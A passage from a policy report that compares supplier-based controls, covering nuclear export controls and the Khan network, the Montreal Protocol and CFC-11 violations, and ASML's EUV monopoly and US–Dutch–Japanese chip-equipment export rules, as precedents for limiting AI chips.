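| Libya | about ten years, ending in 2003 | $100 million of technology, including warhead designs | Los Angeles Times |
| North Korea | around 2000 | about two dozen centrifuges, with measuring equipment | RUSI |

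This list is probably incomplete. Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) warned that nobody outside the network knew its full extent, and investigators have relied heavily on what Libya and Khan chose to disclose.

Intelligence agencies exposed the network. American intelligence had partly penetrated it by 2000. On 4 October 2003 the Italian coast guard stopped the BBC China, a cargo ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, in an operation arranged by the CIA and Britain's MI6, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over evidence about Khan that led to the closure of a centrifuge operation in Malaysia.

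Export licensing had done much less. The network worked through countries with weak export laws, as the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* notes, and so got round the supplier states' controls. Pakistan belonged to neither the treaty nor the suppliers' group, and once it had learned to build centrifuges, it was a potential source that the established suppliers did not control.

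In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every country to adopt export controls, including those outside the suppliers' group. The group adopted a "catch-all" rule, under which a government can block exports of an unlisted item if it may be meant for a weapons programme. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) came five years after Khan's confession and imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies. RUSI finds that no comparable network has appeared since, but the leak had lasting effects, and Iran has gone on to develop at least four generations of centrifuge.

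### Why DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

CFCs don't catch fire and aren't poisonous, so they became popular in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

The American company DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with about half of the US market and a quarter of the world's. It was not a chokepoint firm, because several other chemical companies in America, Europe and Japan made the same products, and a customer that DuPont refused could have bought from one of them. Any effective limit had to cover all the main producers, so their governments had to agree on it.

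DuPont fought CFC regulation for a decade. In the mid-1970s it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone, but it maintained that the evidence fell short. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Around 1980, when further rules began to look unlikely, DuPont cut back its research on substitutes.

In September 1986 DuPont and the main American industry lobby came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. The science had become harder to dismiss, since British researchers had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica the year before. American producers also expected new rules at home, where environmentalists had sued the government to force it to act. A treaty would at least put European and Japanese competitors under the same limits.

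DuPont could also hope to profit from regulation. Its substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained plentiful. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont saw regulation as a way to create a market for the substitutes, in which it expected to have an advantage over smaller rivals. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it could afford the change better than a company that depended on them.

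The profit motive explains DuPont's support for limits on CFCs better than it explains the company's decision to stop making them. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three US senators to stop production. Eleven days later a NASA-led panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the populated northern hemisphere. Before the end of the month, DuPont announced that it would phase out production. Its commercial interests had hardly changed in those three weeks, so the new evidence and the embarrassment of its old promise must have influenced the decision.

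### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996, with small exemptions, though developing countries had until 2010.

The protocol limits both a country's production and its consumption, which it works out from trade and production figures:

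consumption = production + imports − exports

Under the protocol, a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 has consumed 80. From 1993, countries could no longer deduct exports to non-members. If 20 of the 30 tonnes exported went to non-members, the country's consumption rose to 100. A producer therefore could not escape its limit by shipping the surplus to non-members.

Article 4 went further and banned trade in CFCs with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990 and, under an amendment, stop exporting to them in 1993. The ban later covered goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could keep trading if it showed that it was meeting the protocol's limits. Each country that joined closed another market to those outside, which gave them more reason to join. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined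 in 1992, probably in part because the ban threatened those exports.

With only a trade ban, countries that had barely begun to use refrigerators would have had little reason to join. China and India, which had large populations and could make CFCs themselves, wanted help paying for the alternatives. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' additional costs of complying. It began with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund later agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

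### The black market and the return of CFC-11

The different deadlines created an opportunity for smugglers. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally after industrial countries had stopped, and Russia kept producing past its deadline. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that needed CFC coolant, which the United States taxed at $5.35 a pound by 1995. Sellers could also pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were chemically identical and still legal to trade.

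Estimates from the time put CFC smuggling into the United States at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. In Miami, officials ranked CFCs second only to drugs among contraband by value. Worldwide estimates for the mid-1990s ranged from about 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year. Smuggling is hard to measure, but even the highest estimate is only about 4% of the roughly one million tonnes the world consumed each year before the protocol. The trade shrank as old equipment wore out and enforcement improved. Donor governments paid Russian factories to shut down, which they did in 2000, and an amendment agreed in 1997 required members to license all imports and exports of CFCs.

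A more serious violation came after the last deadline passed. CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years, so scientists expected its concentration to fall slowly and steadily. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) found that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. The paper used measurements from remote stations to estimate that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation could explain part of the slowdown, but the rest pointed to new, undeclared production.

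The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) narrowed down the location using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. The stations recorded spikes when the wind blew from polluted areas, and weather models traced the air back to its origin. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Much of the world had no suitable station nearby, so the source of the rest could not be located.

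The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile sent investigators to Chinese foam makers. In 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities then announced inspections and seizures. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the violation, according to a second study by Montzka and colleagues in 2021. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

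### Comparing the two treaties

Both regimes relied on someone other than the exporting companies to catch cheats, but CFC violations could be detected from abroad. CFCs escape and spread around the world, so scientists in Hawaii or South Korea could measure emissions from China without its permission. They still took about five years to notice and publish the violation, and people in China had to identify the factories. Centrifuge shipments leave no such trace in the air, and nuclear violations were easier to hide. Iraq concealed its nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the Khan network ran for years before intelligence agencies stopped it.

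The suppliers also had different reasons to cooperate. Nuclear exporters gained some protection against rivals who would sell on easier terms, and they kept most of their customers, since a country that accepted inspection could still buy. CFC producers had to stop selling CFCs but could sell the replacement. An AI safety agreement that only imposed conditions on chip buyers would resemble the nuclear bargain. One that reduced the number of chips sold would cost the suppliers more, and they have no obvious substitute to sell.

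The two treaties differ most in whom they bind. The NPT commits the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament, but the suppliers' rules don't enforce that commitment. In the 1990s Britain's defence ministry even worried that the new dual-use controls might make it harder to buy parts for British weapons. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, required the United States and the European producers to cut CFCs first.

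The CFC treaty is therefore the better precedent for an agreement that would have to restrain the suppliers' own governments, but it was an easy test. The United States had pushed for the treaty, and DuPont, the largest American producer, had come to support limits before the signing, so nobody had to use the company to force an unwilling American government to comply.

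## ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, whereas dozens could make the goods on the nuclear lists and several made CFCs. It also services its machines for as long as they run. If a single supplier can enforce technology rules anywhere, it should be able to here. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. Chinese engineers have been trying to build their own, with help from former ASML employees.

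### How the machine makes and focuses its light

Lithography works like a slide projector, except that it shrinks the picture. Light projects a circuit pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Chemicals then fix part of the coating and wash away the rest. A factory repeats this up to a hundred times with different masks to build one chip. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, so chipmakers wanted to move from deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, to EUV light, at 13.5 nanometres.

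The machine makes this light from tin. ASML says a generator shoots 50,000 molten droplets a second into a vacuum, at 70 metres per second. A weak pulse from a laser made by the German company TRUMPF flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. ZEISS, the German company that makes the machine's optics, puts the temperature at up to about 220,000°C. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a large curved mirror collects.

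Tin also splatters and contaminates the chamber, which according to Heise's *EUV Lithography* was one reason EUV took so long to become ready for mass production. Flattening the droplets first reduced the splatter, and technicians can now clean the chamber because it comes apart in modules. ASML is working on a brighter source that will use 100,000 droplets a second and hit each one three times.

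Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the rest of the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. One set of mirrors spreads the light evenly over the mask, and another shrinks the pattern onto the wafer. Each mirror has a coating of more than 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick, and takes months to make. ZEISS says that if a mirror were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre.

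Even these mirrors lose light at every reflection. ASML does not disclose how much reaches the wafer, but if each mirror reflected 70% of the light, ten in a row would pass on less than 3%. With a dim source, each wafer needs a longer exposure, so a laboratory machine could print a perfect pattern and still be far too slow for a factory. ASML reports that its current standard EUV model handles 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one.

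### The resolution formula

Engineers estimate the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure with a short formula:

feature size = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Feature size here means half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and a wider cone captures finer detail. The factor k covers everything else, such as the mask design and the light-sensitive coating. Good engineering lowers k, but not below 0.25 for a regular pattern of lines made in a single exposure.

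| Machine | k | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 0.28 | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 40 nm |
| EUV | 0.30 | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type | 0.30 | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 7 nm |

EUV prints finer lines than immersion DUV because its wavelength is 14 times shorter. This outweighs immersion DUV's much larger aperture, which is possible because water between the lens and the wafer lets in light at steeper angles. To match EUV's 12 nanometres in one exposure, an immersion machine would need a k of about 0.09, which is physically impossible. Chipmakers can get around this limit by splitting one pattern over several exposures, but each extra exposure adds time, cost and a chance of misalignment.

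These sizes do not match the names of chip generations, which are only labels for stages of progress. The "3-nanometre" generation, for example, has no lines three nanometres apart.

### Why only ASML sells one

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. Factories first used the technology to make commercial chips in 2019, after ASML had spent billions of euros on research, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Few companies could have waited that long for a product. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that had been ASML's main competitors, gave up on building EUV machines.

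Chipmakers helped fund the development of EUV. In the late 1990s Intel and others paid for EUV research at US national laboratories, and ASML joined that programme in 1999. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML for about €3.9 billion and to contribute almost €1.4 billion to its research, including work on EUV. ASML passed the money for the shares on to its other shareholders, so only the research contribution was a subsidy. The deal helped make the three companies dependent on one supplier, but without such funding there would probably have been no EUV machine.

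A competitor would also need ASML's approximately 5,100 suppliers. The optics would be especially hard to copy. ZEISS has worked on them for more than 25 years and has applied for over 1,500 EUV-related patents. In 2016, ASML agreed to buy a quarter of the ZEISS division that makes the optics.

No other company outside China appears close to selling an EUV machine, although profits as high as ASML's would normally attract competitors. ASML's gross margin was 52.8% in 2025, and customers are eager to place orders for as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). Demand for its machines should exceed supply in 2027 and 2028.

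The light source gives the United States some power over ASML's Dutch machines. ASML had struggled to get a bright enough source, and in 2013 it bought its developer, Cymer of San Diego. American export rules apply to equipment exported from California, and the light source adds to the share of the finished machine's content that comes from the US. In 2018, however, that share was too small for the United States to block a sale to China.

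### The sale that the Dutch government let lapse

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer for about $150 million. ASML has never named the buyer, but press reports identified it as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes what happened next, citing mostly unnamed officials.

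American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The 25% de minimis rule would have let them do so only if the machine contained more than about $37.5 million of controlled American content. The Commerce Department audited the machine, and one of Reuters' sources said it contained less than that. Washington could in theory have stopped light sources from leaving California, but this would have threatened the supply of machines to Intel, Samsung and TSMC too. The 0% rule for some lithography machines did not yet exist in 2019, so the United States had to persuade the Dutch to block the sale.

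The two governments held at least four rounds of talks. Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Netherlands embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited The Hague in June and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. On 18 July Rutte went to the White House, where Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the matter with Dutch officials. During the visit Rutte received a classified intelligence report on what might happen if China got the technology.

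The licence had already expired, unused, on 30 June, so the intelligence report could have influenced only the decision whether to renew it. The Dutch government normally considers a renewal within eight weeks, and its public database showed no new licence in that time. Reuters concluded that the American pressure appeared to have worked. The timing supports this, but the Dutch government never gave its reasons. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the government had sovereign discretion over such licences.

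Three things made it easy for the Netherlands to agree. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement already controlled lithography equipment, so ASML needed a licence, and the government could stop the sale by leaving the application unanswered, without passing a law or announcing a ban. The cost was also small, because ASML could still ship older machines to China and so expected its sales there to grow in 2020 anyway. Finally, the United States had acted before delivery, unlike in the Toshiba case, so the Dutch had no failure to admit.

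### How ASML keeps track of its machines

ASML has unusually good means of preventing a refused buyer from getting a machine from somebody else's factory. It set them out in a 2026 document, "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", which it circulated in Washington. Bloomberg's Hawkins and Leonard described its contents that June in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 that had gone out of service, with none in China. It wrote that it can automatically detect any interruption, odd behaviour or lost connection, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help because the handling is too specialised.

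EUV machines are few enough to make this kind of control practical. An inspector who visited one working machine a day could see them all in less than a year. By contrast, AI chips number in the millions, and a smuggler can carry one in a suitcase. Liu (2026) points out in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in large cargo planes. It then takes a long time to install and calibrate.

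An EUV machine needs constant upkeep from ASML's staff, which protects it from theft better than its size does. A thief would have to keep finding spare parts and skilled engineers for years. Size alone did not prevent the sale of Toshiba's huge milling machines.

The system has some gaps. A lost connection alerts ASML to a problem, but someone must still go and locate the machine. Remote monitoring also cannot track a machine that its owner has switched off and taken apart, so the count is least reliable for the 26 decommissioned machines, about 8% of the total. Their parts are much easier to move than a whole machine.

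A larger difficulty is that ASML does the counting itself. No international agency checks its count the way the IAEA checks records of nuclear material. Governments have to trust the company's records or investigate for themselves, and in 2026 the American government did not seem to trust the records.

### The American allegation of 2026

In a series of meetings, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML wrote its document after one of these meetings, in April. Hawkins and Leonard repeatedly asked the Commerce Department about this, including whether it had evidence, and got no answer.

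Other senior officials, speaking anonymously, made the narrower accusation that ASML had shipped to China components that could go into an EUV machine and special equipment for transporting one. They declined to show proof, saying the information and its sources were too sensitive, and would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete machine. They also complained about ASML's lawful sales of older machines, a separate dispute that affected how much they trusted the company.

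ASML rejected all of this. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, reports the company's statement that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. A valve or sensor that fits both old and new machines could go into an EUV system without having been specially designed for it, so the officials and ASML may both be telling the truth about ordinary components. The nuclear suppliers spent years defining a very similar phrase for the same reason. The officials and ASML directly contradict each other, however, about transport equipment.

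*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that no evidence for the American claims has become public and that US officials had aired similar suspicions before. The claims could still be true, since Japan also denied the Toshiba sale at first and intelligence agencies often cannot publish what they know. A supplier's home state can check for itself if it wants to, as Norway did by searching Kongsberg's archives. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that customs officers could investigate and prosecutors could step in if they found crimes, but that the government had not started any action over the American claims.

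Washington's behaviour also gives reason to doubt that it has strong evidence. Hawkins and Leonard asked the officials why, if they had proof of a machine in China, the government had not punished anyone or tightened its policy. The officials declined to comment. Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested that the concern might reflect Chinese progress with older tools. He added that an EUV machine would be of limited use without advanced equipment from other foreign companies that face restrictions.

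On the public evidence, China is unlikely to have a working ASML EUV machine. Some EUV-related parts may well have reached the country, whether or not ASML sent them.

### The Chinese prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine and had been testing it since early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Most of the details came from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, which the Chinese government runs in secret and Huawei helps coordinate.

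The team relied on former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired. The two people said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. In 2019, the year the Dutch licence expired, China launched a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit arrived to find that his identity card carried a false name and that former colleagues were also working under aliases. China also recruited Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology. His group at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

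ASML can do little about former employees. European privacy laws limit how far it can track them, and it has had trouble enforcing confidentiality agreements across borders. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and continued working in Beijing, with Chinese government support, according to court documents. The Dutch government is developing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff who could access sensitive technology.

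The team salvaged components from older ASML machines, which are not hard to find, since auctions in China were still selling ASML equipment in October 2025. It bought other components from ASML's suppliers on the second-hand market, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the real buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from lithography machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus when they succeed.

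Chinese makers of less advanced machines have also obtained foreign parts. Stanciuc reported in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (September 2026) that a leading Chinese DUV machine contained ZEISS lenses that ZEISS sells only to ASML. An exclusive supply contract evidently does not stop a part from being resold.

The prototype's main weakness was its optics, because the team had struggled to get anything like ZEISS's mirrors. A state institute in Changchun fed EUV light into the machine's optical system in early 2025, but the optics still needed a lot of work. This is roughly as one would expect, since the technology leaked through engineers' knowledge of parts such as the light source and through purchases of used components such as lenses, which don't provide the capacity to manufacture such mirrors.

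The Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Either date would be remarkably fast, since ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China has the advantage of knowing the technology works. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that success was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline". He said the important questions were whether the light source had enough power, ran reliably and avoided too much contamination.

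Van Gerven (2025), in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, thought it generous to call the Chinese machine a prototype, since producing EUV light is a long way from producing chips. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that rumours of Chinese advances in lithography had circulated for years without coming true. Reuters' evidence is more specific than a rumour, but even a first working chip would not show that the machine could supply a factory, which needs thousands of good wafers a day.

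### Progress in 2026

The Chinese prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines, but *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026) reported no timetable. Meanwhile, Huawei is trying to make up for its older manufacturing technology with new chip designs and improvements to the rest of the system.

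The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source. The company says that 90% of its components are Chinese and that it could be ready for commercial use in three to five years. If the claim about components is right, it matters more than the prototype's performance, because foreign governments cannot cut off parts that China makes itself. The source's power was only 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines have used sources of about 250 watts or more, which is at least about 17 times as powerful. Langdao Silex also has not yet shown that its source can run stably for long periods. The light source is only one part of the machine, and a different part held up the team in Shenzhen.

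Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China had announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He suspected the publicity was meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure at home, where state-backed projects have to show results and prototypes attract funding.

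The forecasts are closer than they look. The 2030 date was for working chips from a prototype, while Jo's experts were talking about a commercially useful machine, which could take several years longer. A Chinese factory that made chips for the state might also accept a slow and expensive machine that TSMC would not buy. It is reasonable to expect a few chips from Chinese EUV machines in the early 2030s and large-scale production some years later. The refusal to sell would then have delayed China by more than a decade from 2019, but an agreement that relied on ASML alone to limit the supply of advanced chips would work only for a limited time.

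## Older lithography machines and the bargain with the Netherlands and Japan

Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have made their most advanced chips with older immersion DUV machines. ASML sells most of these and Nikon sells the rest, so refusing to sell them to China works only if the Netherlands and Japan both take part. Refusing also costs them far more in lost sales than blocking one EUV machine did, because Chinese customers were already buying immersion machines in large numbers. The United States has bargained with both governments over this trade since 2022, and in 2026 Congress took up a bill that would give them a deadline.

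### How repeated exposures print finer patterns

An immersion machine can print lines about 40 nanometres wide in one exposure. For finer lines, the factory splits the pattern between several masks. With two masks, the first prints every second line, and the factory etches those lines into the wafer before the second prints the rest in the gaps. In the ideal case:

feature size = feature size of one exposure ÷ number of masks

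Three masks bring 40 nanometres down to about 13, close to the 12 that EUV manages in one exposure.

The masks have to line up, however. Engineers use the term overlay for the alignment error between one exposure and the next. If the lines are 13 nanometres wide, an overlay of 3 nanometres moves a line by almost a quarter of its width. ASML's newer immersion models align the masks better than its older ones, though they print no finer in a single exposure. Governments have therefore used overlay to decide which models to control.

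Factories can also multiply lines without a new mask for each set. They print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each with a thin film, and then remove the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. Repeating the process doubles the number again. This moves much of the work from the lithography machine to deposition and etching tools, many of them American or Japanese. A government that wants to stop a factory from making advanced chips therefore has good reason to control those tools too.

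Extra exposures cost money and spoil chips. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers and each exposure leaves 99% of the chips undamaged. With one EUV exposure per layer, about 90% of the chips survive (0.99^10). With three immersion exposures per layer, about 74% survive (0.99^30). Real yields depend on other factors too, but small losses multiply in this way.

The method can still work commercially. TSMC used it for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and brought in EUV afterwards.

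### The American rules of October 2022

Until 2023, exporters generally needed no licence to send an immersion machine to China. The Wassenaar Arrangement controlled lithography machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or less, but it calculated feature size as wavelength × k ÷ numerical aperture, with k fixed at 0.35. For immersion machines, this gave 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, so the list did not cover them even though factories were using them to print finer lines.

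On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It had consulted its main allies but acted alone, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. The rules targeted processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better and advanced memory. Sellers now needed a licence to supply any Chinese buyer with eleven types of equipment used only to make advanced chips, and officials would normally refuse it.

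The rules for equipment that could make both old and new chips depended on the factory. SMIC could buy it for a plant making 28-nanometre chips but not for one making 14-nanometre chips. Taiwanese and South Korean companies with factories in China received one-year permits to keep buying.

CSIS gives two reasons why Washington moved first. Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, and Washington wanted to show its allies that it would bear costs itself. Moving first was risky because Dutch and Japanese firms could have taken the business that American firms had to give up. They had mostly stayed out of product lines that American companies dominated, but a large Chinese market without American competitors might have made the investment worthwhile. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but perhaps only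 a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

The United States therefore wanted the two governments to stop their companies from filling the gap. It also wanted them to hold back advanced lithography machines, which no American company makes. In 2019 Dutch and Japanese firms had over 99% of the world market for the machines that project patterns onto wafers.

The rules also restricted work by Americans, and within days ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

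### The understanding of January 2023

The three governments reached agreement in late January 2023 but published no text. Some officials told CSIS they preferred to call it an "understanding" because the governments had yet to settle some details. CSIS thought the governments were keeping quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Sources confirmed to CSIS that the agreement covered both lithography and the replacement of American tools. The details emerged only as each country wrote its own rules.

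Japan acted first, announcing controls in March on 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning wafers, depositing films, etching and lithography. The controls took effect on 23 July. Because they covered all destinations, Japan could say that it had not singled China out, though China was not among the 42 countries and territories given simpler procedures.

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in late 2022 that her country would not copy the American rules exactly. She later told parliament that new controls were meant to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence on others, and preserve the Dutch lead in technology. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i immersion machine and newer models, which had an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less.

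This left out two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, although factories could use them to make 7-nanometre chips through repeated exposures. That autumn, Washington itself put both models under US licensing by removing the de minimis threshold for immersion machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres if they were going to a factory that made advanced chips.

The American rule had an exception for countries that put the machines on their own control lists. Japan qualified because it had already listed them. The Netherlands listed them in September 2024, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to sell the two models. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. To regain the power to decide on these sales, the Dutch government had to control machines it had originally chosen not to control.

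| Period | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to China | NXT:2000i and newer to China |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2023 | generally no licence | generally no licence |
| From September 2023 | generally no licence | Dutch licence |
| From November 2023 | US licence for factories making advanced chips | Dutch licence |
| From September 2024 | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| Under the MATCH Act as introduced | refusal, except for existing foreign-owned factories | refusal, except for existing foreign-owned factories |

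The United States made a similar exception in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries. The Dutch government added measuring and inspection equipment to its own list in April 2025. These exemptions let allies avoid American jurisdiction, but only for as long as their own rules stayed close enough to Washington's.

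### What refusal cost, and who paid

ASML's business in China grew after the controls began. Its results put China at 14% of its machine sales in 2022 and 41% in 2024. The share was 33% in 2025, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*, and TrendForce reports 14% for the second quarter of 2026. Applying these shares to ASML's total machine sales gives approximate values:

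| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion |

Buying ahead of new rules explains only part of the increase. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill faster when chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023. But the controls let sales to China quadruple in two years, so they were clearly not an embargo. Dutch licensing kept the newest immersion models from many Chinese buyers, while ASML profited greatly from the sales that were still allowed.

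In March 2024 the Dutch government announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and the electricity grid around Eindhoven to keep ASML in the country, after the company suggested it might expand abroad. ASML had complained mainly about crowded infrastructure and tighter limits on foreign workers and students, so the money was not compensation for lost exports. Still, it gave the company a benefit that Washington could not easily take away. The Dutch government also has a political reason to keep ASML, because its legal power over the company depends on ASML staying in the country.

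Export rules threatened the sales of several Japanese companies. Tokyo Electron, the country's largest toolmaker, earned nearly half its revenue in China in the spring of 2024. It competes directly with American makers of deposition and etching tools and stood to gain if Japan's rules were looser than the American ones, so the American toolmakers wanted the same rules for everyone. They were also losing sales. The Next Web reports that Applied Materials projected up to $710 million in lost Chinese revenue in its fiscal year.

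China also tried to deter compliance. When Prime Minister Rutte visited Beijing in 2024, Xi Jinping told him that the Chinese people had a right to "legitimate development", according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Xi told President Biden that China would not "sit back and watch" if the United States tried to hold back China's development. China has since given itself legal powers to punish companies that help enforce foreign restrictions.

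### The quarrel over servicing

Governments cannot use export licences to recall a machine already sold, but they could make it less useful by banning servicing. By April 2024 the United States was pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some of its machines in China. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that ASML and others were still servicing machines there.

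Cutting off servicing is the only measure that could undo some of the stockpiling. CNAS cites experts who think China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without servicing. FDD Action (2026), a Washington group that lobbies for tighter controls, estimates that a ban on sales of the best DUV machines and on servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Both groups want such a ban, and neither documents how long an immersion machine runs without its maker's help. Chinese engineers have years of experience with these machines and can strip old ones for parts, so output would probably decline gradually.

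Supplier states would also lose information if they banned servicing. An ASML engineer who visits a factory can see whether a machine is still there and may learn something about how it is used. Without those visits, governments would have to rely more on intelligence agencies and on people inside the factory. Farrell and Newman described this choice between cutting off an adversary and watching it.

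### How much China got anyway

Most of the equipment reached China lawfully. In October 2025 the US House committee on competition with China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The increase shows that gaps between American, Dutch and Japanese rules gave Chinese factories time to stock up. But the total includes many tools for ordinary chips, so it does not measure how much the controls missed.

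The new Dutch licensing rule took effect in September 2023, but ASML held licences that let it keep shipping restricted machines until the end of the year. The Dutch government revoked one of those licences shortly before it was due to expire, which stopped a small number of deliveries. Most of the orders had presumably already shipped.

Rules that depend on what a factory makes are also hard to police. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that an enclosed bridge carried wafers between two neighbouring SMIC buildings, only one of which was under the strictest American restrictions. A supplier could lawfully ship a tool to the less restricted building, and the tool could still help make advanced chips next door. The MATCH Act's sponsors also want to close another gap, the supply of foreign parts for Chinese-made machines.

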